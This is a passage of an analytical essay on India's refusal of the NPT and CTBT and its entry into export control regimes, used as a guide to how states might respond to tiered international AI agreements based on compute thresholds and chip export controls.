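# India's record with nonproliferation treaties and export control regimes as a guide to AI agreements

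## What are the treaties and export control groups in question, and what does "tiered" mean?

India is one of nine countries with nuclear weapons. It refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and, in 1996, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), calling both discriminatory. Yet it has joined other arms control treaties, and since 2008 it has traded in civil nuclear goods under an exemption that the main supplier countries wrote for it alone. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three of the four groups through which supplier states coordinate export controls. The fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has not admitted it.

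This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because people who want international rules for AI often look to nuclear models. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for work on superintelligence. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, discussed the comparison in Asterisk that year. Such rules would very likely impose different obligations on different states. India has objected to this feature of nuclear rules for more than half a century. How much its record can tell us about AI depends on what it refused and what it accepted, so this section first describes the treaties and export control groups.

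### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban

The NPT divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs). The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Any other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since acquired nuclear weapons. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six warheads before joining.

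The two classes have different duties. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand weapons to anyone and not to help other countries make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to make or acquire them, and they accept inspections to prove it. In exchange, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to share equipment and knowledge for it. In Article VI, every member also promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. As Robichaud points out, that promise has no timeline, and the five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons in the meantime.

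The other members also cannot easily change the arrangement. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block a change to the 1967 cut-off. The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

The inspections are called safeguards. The IAEA checks a country's accounts of its nuclear material and visits its facilities to confirm that nothing has gone into weapons. How much a country must open to inspection depends on its status under the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon members accept full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA calls "comprehensive" and which cover all nuclear material in the country. By May 2023 the agency had concluded such agreements with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer some facilities, and the agency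 chooses which of those to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel, all outside the treaty, have agreements that cover only listed facilities and materials. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the listed items in those three countries had stayed in peaceful use. That finding does not cover unlisted items, which in India's case include the weapons programme.

The CTBT applies the same rule to all members, banning every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, anywhere. The earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered only tests above ground, under water and in space, and the nuclear-weapon states went on testing underground, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) recounts. The UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT on 10 September 1996.

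Three decades later the CTBT is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it, according to the summary of Article XIV in *Text of the Treaty* by CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the 44, which include India, are the countries that took part in the negotiating conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (CTBTO, 2026), but nine of the 44 had not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Of those nine, only India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. India found the CTBT discriminatory because the ban left existing arsenals in place, so a rule with the same wording for every country can still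 meet the objection that India raised against the NPT.

### How an export control regime differs from a treaty

A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while an export control regime is a group of supplier states that agree, without legal obligation, on lists of sensitive goods and guidelines for selling them. Each member then writes the lists into its own legislation. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes itself as "an informal political understanding" and has no means of verifying that its members comply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not check its participants' compliance either (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

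A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. Officials there weigh the sale against the agreed guidelines and grant or refuse the licence, and the group never votes on a sale. If another member has already refused to sell the same item to the same buyer, the officials consult that government before deciding, so that the buyer cannot go from one supplier to the next.

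The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes all its decisions by consensus, including whom to admit, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. A single member government can therefore keep an applicant waiting indefinitely. By contrast, any state may join the NPT at any time, but the treaty has already determined which class of member it will be.

A country outside a regime can still follow its rules through unilateral adherence, which means applying the regime's lists and guidelines at home. For the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the government also announces this in a letter to the head of the IAEA. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence to the Australia Group in 2025, the first countries to do so in ten years, according to Australia Group (2026). Adherents take on the same controls as members but have no vote when the lists change. Members gain influence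 and information more than goods. The MTCR, for example, states that membership entitles no one to another member's technology.

Four regimes matter for India.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) controls nuclear material, reactors and related equipment, along with ordinary industrial goods that could help a weapons programme. Seven supplier countries began it in 1975 in response to India's test of the year before, for which India had drawn plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. It now has 48 participating governments.
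- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) controls rockets, drones and their parts. The G7 countries founded it in 1987, and it has 35 members.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement controls conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The list has whole categories for electronics and for computers. Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* names 42 participating states.
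- The Australia Group controls chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve to make chemical or biological weapons. It comprises 42 countries and the European Union, and every participating state is also a party to the two treaties that ban those weapons, as Australia Group's *About us* notes.

### Four kinds of tier

A tiered obligation is a duty that differs between groups of states or developers under one agreement. AI agreements will probably contain some, because countries differ widely in their ability to do what an agreement might restrict. Few have a company that trains frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and fewer still make the advanced chips this training requires. Robichaud judged computing power to be the factor most likely to limit AI, as enriched uranium and plutonium limit bombs. When he wrote, training a leading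 model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars and needed clusters of servers that outsiders could locate and observe. A duty to report large training runs would therefore apply to only a handful of countries at first, even if it were worded the same for all, and a duty to control chip exports would apply only to the few that have such chips to export.

Tiers come in several forms, and India's record is not the same for each of them.

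In a **fixed-class tier**, a named list or a past date determines which states are in the favoured class, and nothing a state does later can move it into that class. The NPT's 1967 cut-off is the standard example. An AI treaty would have the same structure if it named the countries that may train frontier models and closed the list.

In a **threshold tier**, a rule applies to anyone who crosses a measured limit. The MTCR reserves its strictest controls for rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Under its guidelines, members are to refuse almost all exports of such systems, whatever the buyer's purpose and whether or not the buyer belongs to the regime. For AI, people most often propose measuring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A country with no large training runs today would have no obligations under such a rule until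 it conducted one.

Which countries a threshold burdens depends largely on the rule attached to it. If countries that cross it must test their models for dangers, the work falls on the countries in the lead. If the agreement forbids crossing it but exempts countries that already have, the burden falls on latecomers, and the threshold begins to resemble a fixed class.

An **access tier** is a supplier's ranking of its customers, which determines who may buy chips or use models and on what terms. The nuclear precedent is the main condition of sale in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its participants supply reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has full-scope safeguards. Because the condition applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, it carries the NPT's two classes of state into the rules of trade. The NSG denies that its guidelines discriminate, on the ground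 that participants must give the same assurances as everyone else when they import. That shows equal treatment of members and outsiders, but not of the NPT's two classes. In 2008 the group set the condition aside for India, a decision usually called the NSG waiver. The text in NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows sales for peaceful purposes to Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards.

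In a **development-based tier**, poorer or later-developing states get lighter duties, or the same duties later. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries with low consumption of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. The NPT reflects this idea only slightly, in a clause that asks members to give "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world" when they share civil nuclear technology.

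One agreement can combine several of these. An AI treaty might impose safety duties above a compute threshold, give developing countries more time to meet them, and let chip suppliers keep ranking their customers.

### India's decisions, 1963 to 2018

Two of the later dates in the table come from the regimes' own notices. MTCR (2016) records India's entry as the 35th member, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017) records its admission to that group the following year. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* covers India's stalled application to the NSG. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) traces how India moved toward the missile regime, from a 2005 joint statement with the United States to its subscription to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code against the spread of ballistic missiles.

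| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Signs and ratifies the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1967 | Signs the Outer Space Treaty (ratifies in 1982) |
| 1968 | Declines to sign the NPT |
| 1973 | Signs the Biological Weapons Convention (ratifies in 1974) |
| May 1974 | Explodes its first nuclear device |
| January 1993 | Signs the Chemical Weapons Convention (ratifies in 1996) |
| 1996 | Refuses to sign the CTBT |
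| May 1998 | Conducts a short series of nuclear tests |
| July 2005 | Issues a joint statement with the United States that covers export controls and civil nuclear trade |
| September 2008 | Obtains the NSG waiver in return for a set of commitments |
| May 2016 | Applies to join the NSG, whose June meeting in Seoul takes no decision |
| June 2016 | Announces its subscription to the Hague Code of Conduct |
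| 27 June 2016 | Joins the MTCR |
| 8 December 2017 | Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement |
| January 2018 | Joins the Australia Group |

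## Why did India refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

India helped set the terms for the treaty it later refused. In September 1965 it joined Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) in a memorandum on how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. None of the eight had nuclear weapons or belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact, and all sat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the body in Geneva that went on to negotiate the NPT. On 19 November the UN General Assembly noted their memorandum "with satisfaction" in resolution 2028 and asked the committee to base a treaty on five principles.

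### What became of the five principles

| Principle in resolution 2028 (1965) | Terms of the 1968 treaty |
|---|---|
| No loopholes through which nuclear or non-nuclear powers could proliferate weapons in any form | Bans handing weapons over and acquiring them, but sets no limit on how many the five nuclear-weapon states build |
| An acceptable balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear powers | Non-nuclear members renounce weapons and accept full-scope safeguards; the five promise not to share weapons and to negotiate |
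| A step towards disarmament, above all nuclear disarmament | Article VI promises negotiations in good faith, with no deadline |
| Acceptable and workable provisions to make the treaty effective | Compulsory inspections for non-nuclear members only |
| No interference with regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | Article VII preserves the right to create them |

The treaty kept the fifth principle almost word for word. The dispute over the others was largely about what "proliferate" means. The United States and the Soviet Union meant the spread of weapons to new owners, and by that definition the treaty roughly meets the resolution's terms. India also counted the growth of existing arsenals, which a ban on transfers does not slow. But the resolution, which India had endorsed, called only for an "acceptable" balance, not identical duties. So in the 1960s India was objecting to a bad bargain between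 two classes of state, and had not yet ruled out every treaty that distinguished between them.

Indian ministers and diplomats treated non-proliferation as a part of disarmament throughout the talks. The foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, began his statement to the lower house of Parliament on 27 March 1967 by recalling that the General Assembly had wanted the Geneva committee to negotiate general and complete disarmament (Lok Sabha, *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1967). That August the two superpowers presented identical drafts of a treaty, which mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The disarmament promise that became Article VI entered the text the following January, after pressure from the non-aligned members. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, spoke of the August drafts as work in progress, describing them in the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament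 as the two governments' "ideas", which should help members to negotiate "an adequate and acceptable treaty".

India also objected that the treaty denies non-nuclear countries the right to set off nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as mining and excavation. The treaty does so because the same devices could be used as weapons. A. Vinod Kumar, an Indian scholar of nuclear policy, observes that India insisted on this right while saying very little about how it would use the technology.

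India abstained when the General Assembly voted on the finished treaty in June 1968, and then declined to sign it. Arundhati Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* quotes Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's explanation to Parliament, which based the refusal on "enlightened self interest and the considerations of national security". She complained that the nuclear powers claimed a right to keep making weapons while asking other countries to give up weapons they needed for their own defence. Yet she also said that India did not intend to make nuclear weapons, and had decided this years earlier for reasons unconnected with the treaty.

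### The cut-off date

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cutoff for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state, so no country could respond to the rule by testing a bomb in time. China had beaten the cutoff by about 26 months, having tested its first bomb in October 1964. It took no part in the Geneva talks and at first refused to sign, but it could still join as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992.

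In Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with India from 1998 as US deputy secretary of state, describes Indian resentment of the treaty. Indians asked why the world's largest tyranny could have the bomb and its largest democracy could not. The reply was that China already had the bomb when the treaty was created, so other countries had to accept it as a fact. India found that neither logical nor fair, and after its 1974 nuclear test it could point to an existing nuclear capability of its own.

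The drafters fixed a cutoff date because otherwise any country could have become a recognized nuclear-weapon state by testing, which the treaty was meant to prevent. But the date also left India with no way to gain that status. This probably mattered less in 1968 than it did later, because a government that disclaimed any wish for nuclear weapons could hardly complain loudly that it had missed the deadline for getting them. Kumar asks whether India's leaders misjudged what the treaty would mean for them, or held out false hopes of a balanced text, when they let the date pass without a test.

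### China and the search for a guarantee

China defeated India in a short war on their Himalayan border in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. India responded to the test by seeking security guarantees from the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. According to Talbott's Brookings account, the effort failed. Washington had no intention of committing itself to fight China over another border dispute, and thought India sympathised with Moscow. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri made one attempt on a visit to London. IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, says observers saw it as a desperate effort to resist demands at home for a bomb. War with Pakistan followed in 1965. Shastri died the next year, and Indira Gandhi kept seeking a guarantee without success.

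In June 1968, Security Council resolution 255 welcomed the three powers' intention to help any non-nuclear member of the NPT that came under nuclear attack or threat. India rejected this assurance, which covered only countries that joined the treaty and promised help through a Council in which each permanent member has a veto. Kumar still finds the rejection puzzling because India had been asking for assurances, and he wonders whether it had really wanted a guarantee aimed at China alone.

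Andrew Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that India sought and received implicit support against China from both superpowers in the 1960s and 1970s, and that this made a bomb less urgent. If he is right, India would not sign away the option of a weapon because it feared China, and it was slow to use that option because it had informal protection.

### Four explanations of the refusal

The Indian government says it refused the treaty because the treaty was discriminatory and would not lead to disarmament. Kumar notes that most Indian writing accepts this explanation and that few scholars have tested it. He doubts that discrimination was India's main reason. His doubt deserves some weight because he is himself a critic of the regime. According to *India and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of his book, he considers the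 regime flawed and discriminatory from the outset.

India's motive for refusing matters for any comparison with AI agreements. A country that refused on principle might accept a fairer treaty, but one that refused because a rival was armed would still want the threat from that rival addressed first.

The timing of India's early disarmament proposals supports the view that it refused the treaty on principle. Ghose points out that India put a resolution on nuclear disarmament to the General Assembly in 1948, and that Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill" in testing in 1954, both well before China had a bomb. India therefore cannot have invented its disarmament policy as an excuse to match China. Kumar, however, finds it inconsistent that India first held that disarmament could realistically come only in phases and then dismissed Article VI, which could have been a first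 phase. India's seven partners in the 1965 memorandum had also asked for the same balance and received the same text, yet all of them eventually joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, with Brazil the last in 1998. Principle alone therefore does not explain why India stayed out.

Security does distinguish India from the other seven, because only India had recently lost a war to a country, China, that then tested a bomb. Indira Gandhi's statements to Parliament also support this explanation. But historians have had little access to Indian government files on nuclear policy. They have worked mainly from parliamentary debates and diplomatic papers, which repeat the official case, and Kumar concludes that claims about China's role in the 1968 decision are still largely conjecture.

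Other scholars explain the refusal by India's concern for status. *The search for a scientific temper* (2010) connects the nuclear programme with India's identity as a former colony. On this account, Indian leaders wanted the material benefits of Western science and believed that India would use it more ethically than the West had. This would help explain why India pursued a nuclear programme while campaigning for disarmament, and why more than two decades passed between its first and second tests. Rudra Chaudhari, reviewing work on India and non-proliferation, lists prestige, security and domestic politics as the three motives that rival schools propose. The status explanation fits well with India's anger at China's privileged place, but it is hard to test because national pride could have led India either to build a bomb early or to make a show of doing without one.

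The last explanation is that India wanted to keep the option of building a weapon. Kumar suggests that the refusal may have been part of a larger plan to develop a self-reliant civil nuclear industry from which India could make weapons if it ever needed them. India's insistence on peaceful explosions and its test six years later both fit this explanation. More direct evidence is disputed. George Perkovich, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, maintains that Shastri approved work on an underground explosion in the 1960s, but IDSA reports that Indian nuclear scientists deny the project existed and that no official document has confirmed it. However, India abstained in June 1968 instead of voting against the treaty, and Kumar suggests from this that it may have considered joining after carrying out an explosion.

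India most likely kept open the option of building nuclear weapons because of China. Wanting that option against China explains why India stayed out of the treaty when Mexico and Nigeria joined, which principle cannot explain. Principle probably shaped the objections India raised and made the refusal easy to defend at home. This account is only probable, because so few of the files are open.

### The 1974 test and its price

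By staying out, India gave up any claim to the civil nuclear help that the treaty promises its members. It faced much more serious consequences after its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, near Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. "We are not a nuclear weapons country," Indira Gandhi said, though she later added that India would keep its options open.

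Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was willing to accept a nuclear-capable India, but Congress overruled him. Talbott recounts that Congress barred nuclear help unless India accepted full-scope safeguards, a condition that became general American law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The NSG, formed in response to the test, later adopted the same condition. Edward Levine writes in *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (2015) that, as a result, neither the United States nor the other NSG members could trade with India even in civil nuclear goods. According to the book reviewed in Modern Diplomacy's *India Short Introductions* (2024), the denial of technology severely hampered India's nuclear energy programme.

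India could have ended the embargo by accepting these safeguards, but that would have meant giving up the option of nuclear weapons. It refused them as a condition of trade, as it had refused them in a treaty, and went without most foreign nuclear supplies until the 2008 exemption. Thirty-four years of economic pressure did not persuade India to accept the lower status of a non-nuclear-weapon state.

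For much of that time, suppliers limited nuclear exports to India over a weapon it had not built. IDSA's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* uses the term "nuclear fatalism" for the suppliers' assumption that a country able to make nuclear weapons will certainly make them. Indira Gandhi considered further tests but held back, and her successors resisted pressure for a weapons programme into the 1980s. Meanwhile, Pakistan was developing a bomb with some help from China, so India's security was worsening along with its access to nuclear supplies.

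### Why the 1995 extension hardened India's position

While the NPT still had a fixed term, a country outside the treaty could hope for better terms when it expired. In June 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi told the United Nations that India would give up the option of becoming a nuclear power if the existing nuclear powers promised to eliminate their arsenals by 2010. According to Ghose, his plan also required them to stop producing nuclear weapons and the material for them, and to agree to ban nuclear tests and the use of nuclear weapons.

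In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a disarmament deadline. The five nuclear-weapon states no longer needed the other members' votes to extend it, and India lost its hope of a new bargain. That October India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reminded the General Assembly that developing countries had proposed the NPT as a balance of responsibilities, and said that this balance "was never honoured".

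India's position also changed in substance. Until 1995 it had mainly demanded that the five nuclear powers give up their weapons. After that, more Indian officials concluded that the privileged group of nuclear powers was permanent and that India should act as a member of it, with or without recognition under the treaty.

### "Nuclear apartheid" as an argument

Jaswant Singh (1998) gave this view its best-known form in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, published the essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He used "nuclear apartheid" to mean two standards of national security, one for countries that nuclear weapons protect and one for the rest.

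1. The security interests of all states are equal and legitimate.
2. The five nuclear-weapon states rely on nuclear deterrence and extend it to their allies, so they cannot consistently say that it would be useless or wrong for India.
3. The 1995 extension made their possession permanent, and general disarmament is not in prospect.
4. India lies between two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, who cooperate with each other. No ally's weapons protect it, and the NPT did not stop the cooperation.
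5. India may therefore acquire nuclear weapons openly until everyone gives them up.

The first three steps are enough to justify refusing the treaty. A state may turn down a bargain it thinks is unfair. India had not joined the NPT, so its nuclear tests did not break any obligation under it.

Complaints about unequal treatment do not justify acquiring the weapon. The inequality would end if every country disarmed or if more countries armed, and the complaint gives no reason to prefer either. Singh accepts both, asking for universal disarmament or "equal security for the entire world". He also says that no nuclear power protects Africa or southern Asia. African governments had the same grievance, but they drew up a treaty making their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. If unequal treatment were a sufficient reason to build a bomb, every non-nuclear member of the NPT would be justified in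 building one. Singh is unlikely to want that, since he spends much of his essay protesting against the spread of nuclear technology to Pakistan.

The case for the weapon therefore depends on the fourth step, which is an argument from danger. That argument would be just as strong if the treaty had never divided states into classes. Whether it succeeds depends on how serious the threat was and whether an open arsenal would reduce it. Within a week of the tests, the Indian journalist Praful Bidwai (1998) argued in *India has shot itself in the head* that the threats to India had recently diminished and that testing had made the country less secure.

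Bidwai's article also shows a weakness in the second step. Accusing the nuclear powers of inconsistency is a fair reply to Washington, but it does not answer someone who thinks deterrence is wrong for everybody, and the Indian government had itself said for half a century that deterrence was immoral and did not work. Bidwai regarded the 1968 refusal as principled and the tests as an abandonment of that principle. He noted that Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton on 11 May justified the tests by citing China and Pakistan and did not mention an unequal nuclear order. The letter is better evidence of motive than an essay written months later to persuade American readers, although the letter was also meant to persuade.

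The timing of the third step is open to challenge. Talbott reports that Rajiv Gandhi, while campaigning for disarmament, secretly ordered the steps needed to make components for a testable bomb. Kennedy dates India's undeclared arsenal to the late 1980s and attributes it to fading Soviet support and failed diplomacy. The weapons therefore came before the 1995 extension. Singh, however, blames the extension only for the decision to bring India's nuclear capability into the open. He writes that India could have lived with an undeclared option for as long as no treaty had made other countries' weapons permanently legitimate.

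### India's position now

India still refuses to join the treaty. In October 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution that urged it to join the NPT "promptly and without conditions". The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025) rules out joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state and, in nearly the same words Singh used in 1998, describes India's nuclear status as a reality that other countries have no power to confer. India's legal argument is that treaties bind only those who freely consent to them. At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, India again called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon State", according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Statement by India* (2026), although it cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT's definition.

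India still offers to accept obligations that it chooses itself. In October 2026 Manish Tewari, a Congress party member of Parliament speaking for India, told a General Assembly committee that India would commit in a binding multilateral agreement to two of its existing policies, never to use nuclear weapons first and never to use them against non-nuclear states. IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026) reports that he again called for disarmament under a "non-discriminatory multilateral framework".

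The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans the weapons for all its members on equal terms. India took no part in negotiating it and says that it creates no obligations for India. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so if India joined, it would give up its weapons while China and Pakistan kept theirs. India prefers a convention negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, where all the nuclear-armed states have seats and decisions require consensus. Its refusal to join the 2017 treaty supports the security explanation of its decision in 1968, since equal terms are not enough for India while its rivals remain outside.

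The NPT's recent troubles do not appear to have changed India's position. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Their latest five-yearly review ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the deadlock mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions. As a non-member, India had no vote, and it appears to have made no official comment on the outcome.

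Some analysts think India should worry about the NPT weakening. Sanaa Alvira argues in VCDNP's *Memo from New York* (2026), a summary from a Vienna research centre, that India benefits from the treaty it rejects. The NPT provides what little multilateral pressure there is on China's growing arsenal. India has also built much of its reputation as a responsible nuclear power by voluntarily following the treaty's norms, and Alvira expects that reputation to matter less as the norms weaken.

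## Why did India block a test ban it had once proposed?

Unlike the NPT, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) puts the same duty on every member. India had asked for such a ban long before the nuclear powers were ready to agree to one. Nehru proposed a standstill on nuclear testing on 2 April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb test exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation. Indian governments kept calling for a ban for four decades, though in the 1960s and 1970s they wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. In 1993 India, the United States and more than 100 other countries sponsored the General Assembly resolution that called for negotiations. But when the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty on 10 September 1996, India declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

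Dinshaw Mistry's *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998) shows that India changed its position only after negotiations on the treaty had begun. When talks opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, India wanted a permanent ban that covered even the smallest nuclear explosion. It did not make its signature depend on disarmament, and unlike some other non-aligned countries, it did not ask for limits on laboratory work. It argued that certain "key" countries had to belong from the start, which Mistry takes as a sign that India expected to be one of them. By the summer of 1996 it still wanted every test banned, but it had reversed its position on laboratory work, disarmament and its own membership.

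### The sequence of 1996

Most of the August dates below come from *Statement Re* (1996), which the foreign minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, made to Parliament on 26 August. Most of the rest come from Mistry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January | India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, asks for a ban without loopholes and for talks on eliminating nuclear weapons by a set time |
| 28 May | The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, presents a full draft |
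| 20 June | Ghose announces that India cannot subscribe to the draft |
| 26 June | India withdraws its stations from the treaty's planned monitoring network |
| 28 June | Ramaker's revised draft makes entry into force depend on 44 states, including India |
| 8 August | Ghose says India will oppose the treaty unless the entry-into-force article changes |
| 16 August | The negotiating committee reports no consensus on the text or on sending it forward |
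| 20 August | Ghose refuses to let the conference send the text to the General Assembly in any form |
| 22 August | India blocks a special report to the Assembly, and Australia takes the text there itself |
| 10 September | The Assembly adopts the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions |
| 24 September | The treaty opens for signature |

In June India refused to sign the test ban, and in August it tried to stop the conference from producing a treaty at all. It could do this alone because the conference works by consensus. The Assembly decides by vote, and only Bhutan and Libya sided with India there.

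Ghose objected to the detour. When the text began to circulate as a conference document on 22 August, she stated for the record at the Conference on Disarmament that the negotiating committee had reached no consensus on it. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), she told reporters after the vote that the text the Assembly had approved was identical to the Conference's but was not a Conference text.

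### Explosions and laboratories

The treaty bans nuclear weapon test explosions and any other nuclear explosion. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reported that India wanted to drop the word "explosion", because weapon designers can do useful work without a nuclear explosion. In a subcritical test, they use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material that never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can also simulate a full explosion on a computer. The treaty allows both.

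Past testing matters most for simulation, because designers check their models against measurements from real explosions. The five nuclear-weapon states had carried out more than 2,000 test explosions, according to Outlook India, and India had carried out one. In January Ghose asked for a treaty that left no loophole for non-explosive development, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). By 20 August she was predicting that subcritical tests, lasers and simulations built on old test data would produce a new generation of weapons, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). In *India and the CTBT negotiations* (2015), Ghose said the wording discriminated between states according to the scientific knowledge they had at the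 time.

The last rounds of testing strengthened this complaint. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996 and then stopped. On 20 June 1996, according to the record of the Conference on Disarmament, Ghose complained that governments were defending such tests as a way to finish new designs and collect data for simulation. China held its last test on 29 July, more than five weeks after India had said it would not sign.

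John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered India's objections on 1 August. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), he said that nobody could verify limits on non-explosive work, and that American programmes to keep old warheads reliable would not produce new types. The nuclear powers had also given up exceptions they had wanted. The United States had sought one for experiments with very small nuclear yields, Britain and France for occasional safety tests, Russia for tests under a ten-ton threshold, and China for peaceful explosions.

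Holum was right about verification. Inspectors would have had to watch weapons laboratories around the clock, which Mistry thinks most governments would have found unacceptable. India itself had asked for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993, but in January 1996 it said the limits of verification should not narrow the ban.

But a rule may still favour one side even if it is the only one that can be enforced. Most members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they lost little by renouncing tests. The five nuclear-weapon states lost more, including some exotic weapon projects that Holum listed, but they kept their test data and proven designs. The ban restricted India, Pakistan and Israel most, because they had no such stock of test data and had made no promise under the NPT. How much it restricted them depended on the weapons they wanted. Mistry notes that a country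 can build a crude fission bomb without testing it, but needs tests for more advanced designs.

### No date for disarmament

India also wanted the treaty to commit its members to eliminating nuclear weapons within a set period. In the first week of the 1996 session, it submitted three working papers that tied the preamble and the entry-into-force article to a disarmament timetable, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Ghose justified the demand on 20 June by saying that non-binding references to disarmament in other treaties had "been treated with complete disregard". The permanent extension of the NPT a year earlier had also removed the last occasion for demanding stronger commitments.

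Indian accounts of the demand differ. Outlook India reported early in 1996 that the amendment specified a ten-year period. In August Ghose said that India had not sought a specific time frame, only a commitment in the operative part of the treaty. Ten days later, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996), Prakash Shah, India's ambassador in New York, said that India had asked only for a commitment in the preamble, with no date. Either India reduced its demand as the deadline approached, or its diplomats later understated what it had been.

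Holum replied that if President Kennedy had refused every partial step until he could have everything, atmospheric nuclear tests would still be legal. The example is awkward for India, which signed the 1963 partial ban even though it contained no disarmament timetable. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the conference, had already said in February that the United States would negotiate reductions multilaterally once every country with nuclear stockpiles or programmes put its own up for negotiation, which India was not offering to do.

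Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told the conference on 20 August that India had not insisted on this link when it sponsored the 1993 resolution, and he called the demand "a transparent device" for avoiding a test ban. Akram was not neutral, but Mistry's reading of the Indian statements from 1993 and 1994 supports his claim about the timing.

Many countries shared India's grievance that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament. On 27 June, thirteen non-aligned members of the conference asked for a stronger preamble with agreed time frames for eliminating nuclear weapons, but Britain, France and the United States refused. Most non-aligned states still signed the treaty, so resentment over the missing timetable was not enough by itself to keep a country out.

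### Article XIV

India's complaints about laboratories and disarmament explain only why it would not sign the treaty. Article XIV, on entry into force, better explains why India also tried to stop other countries from adopting it.

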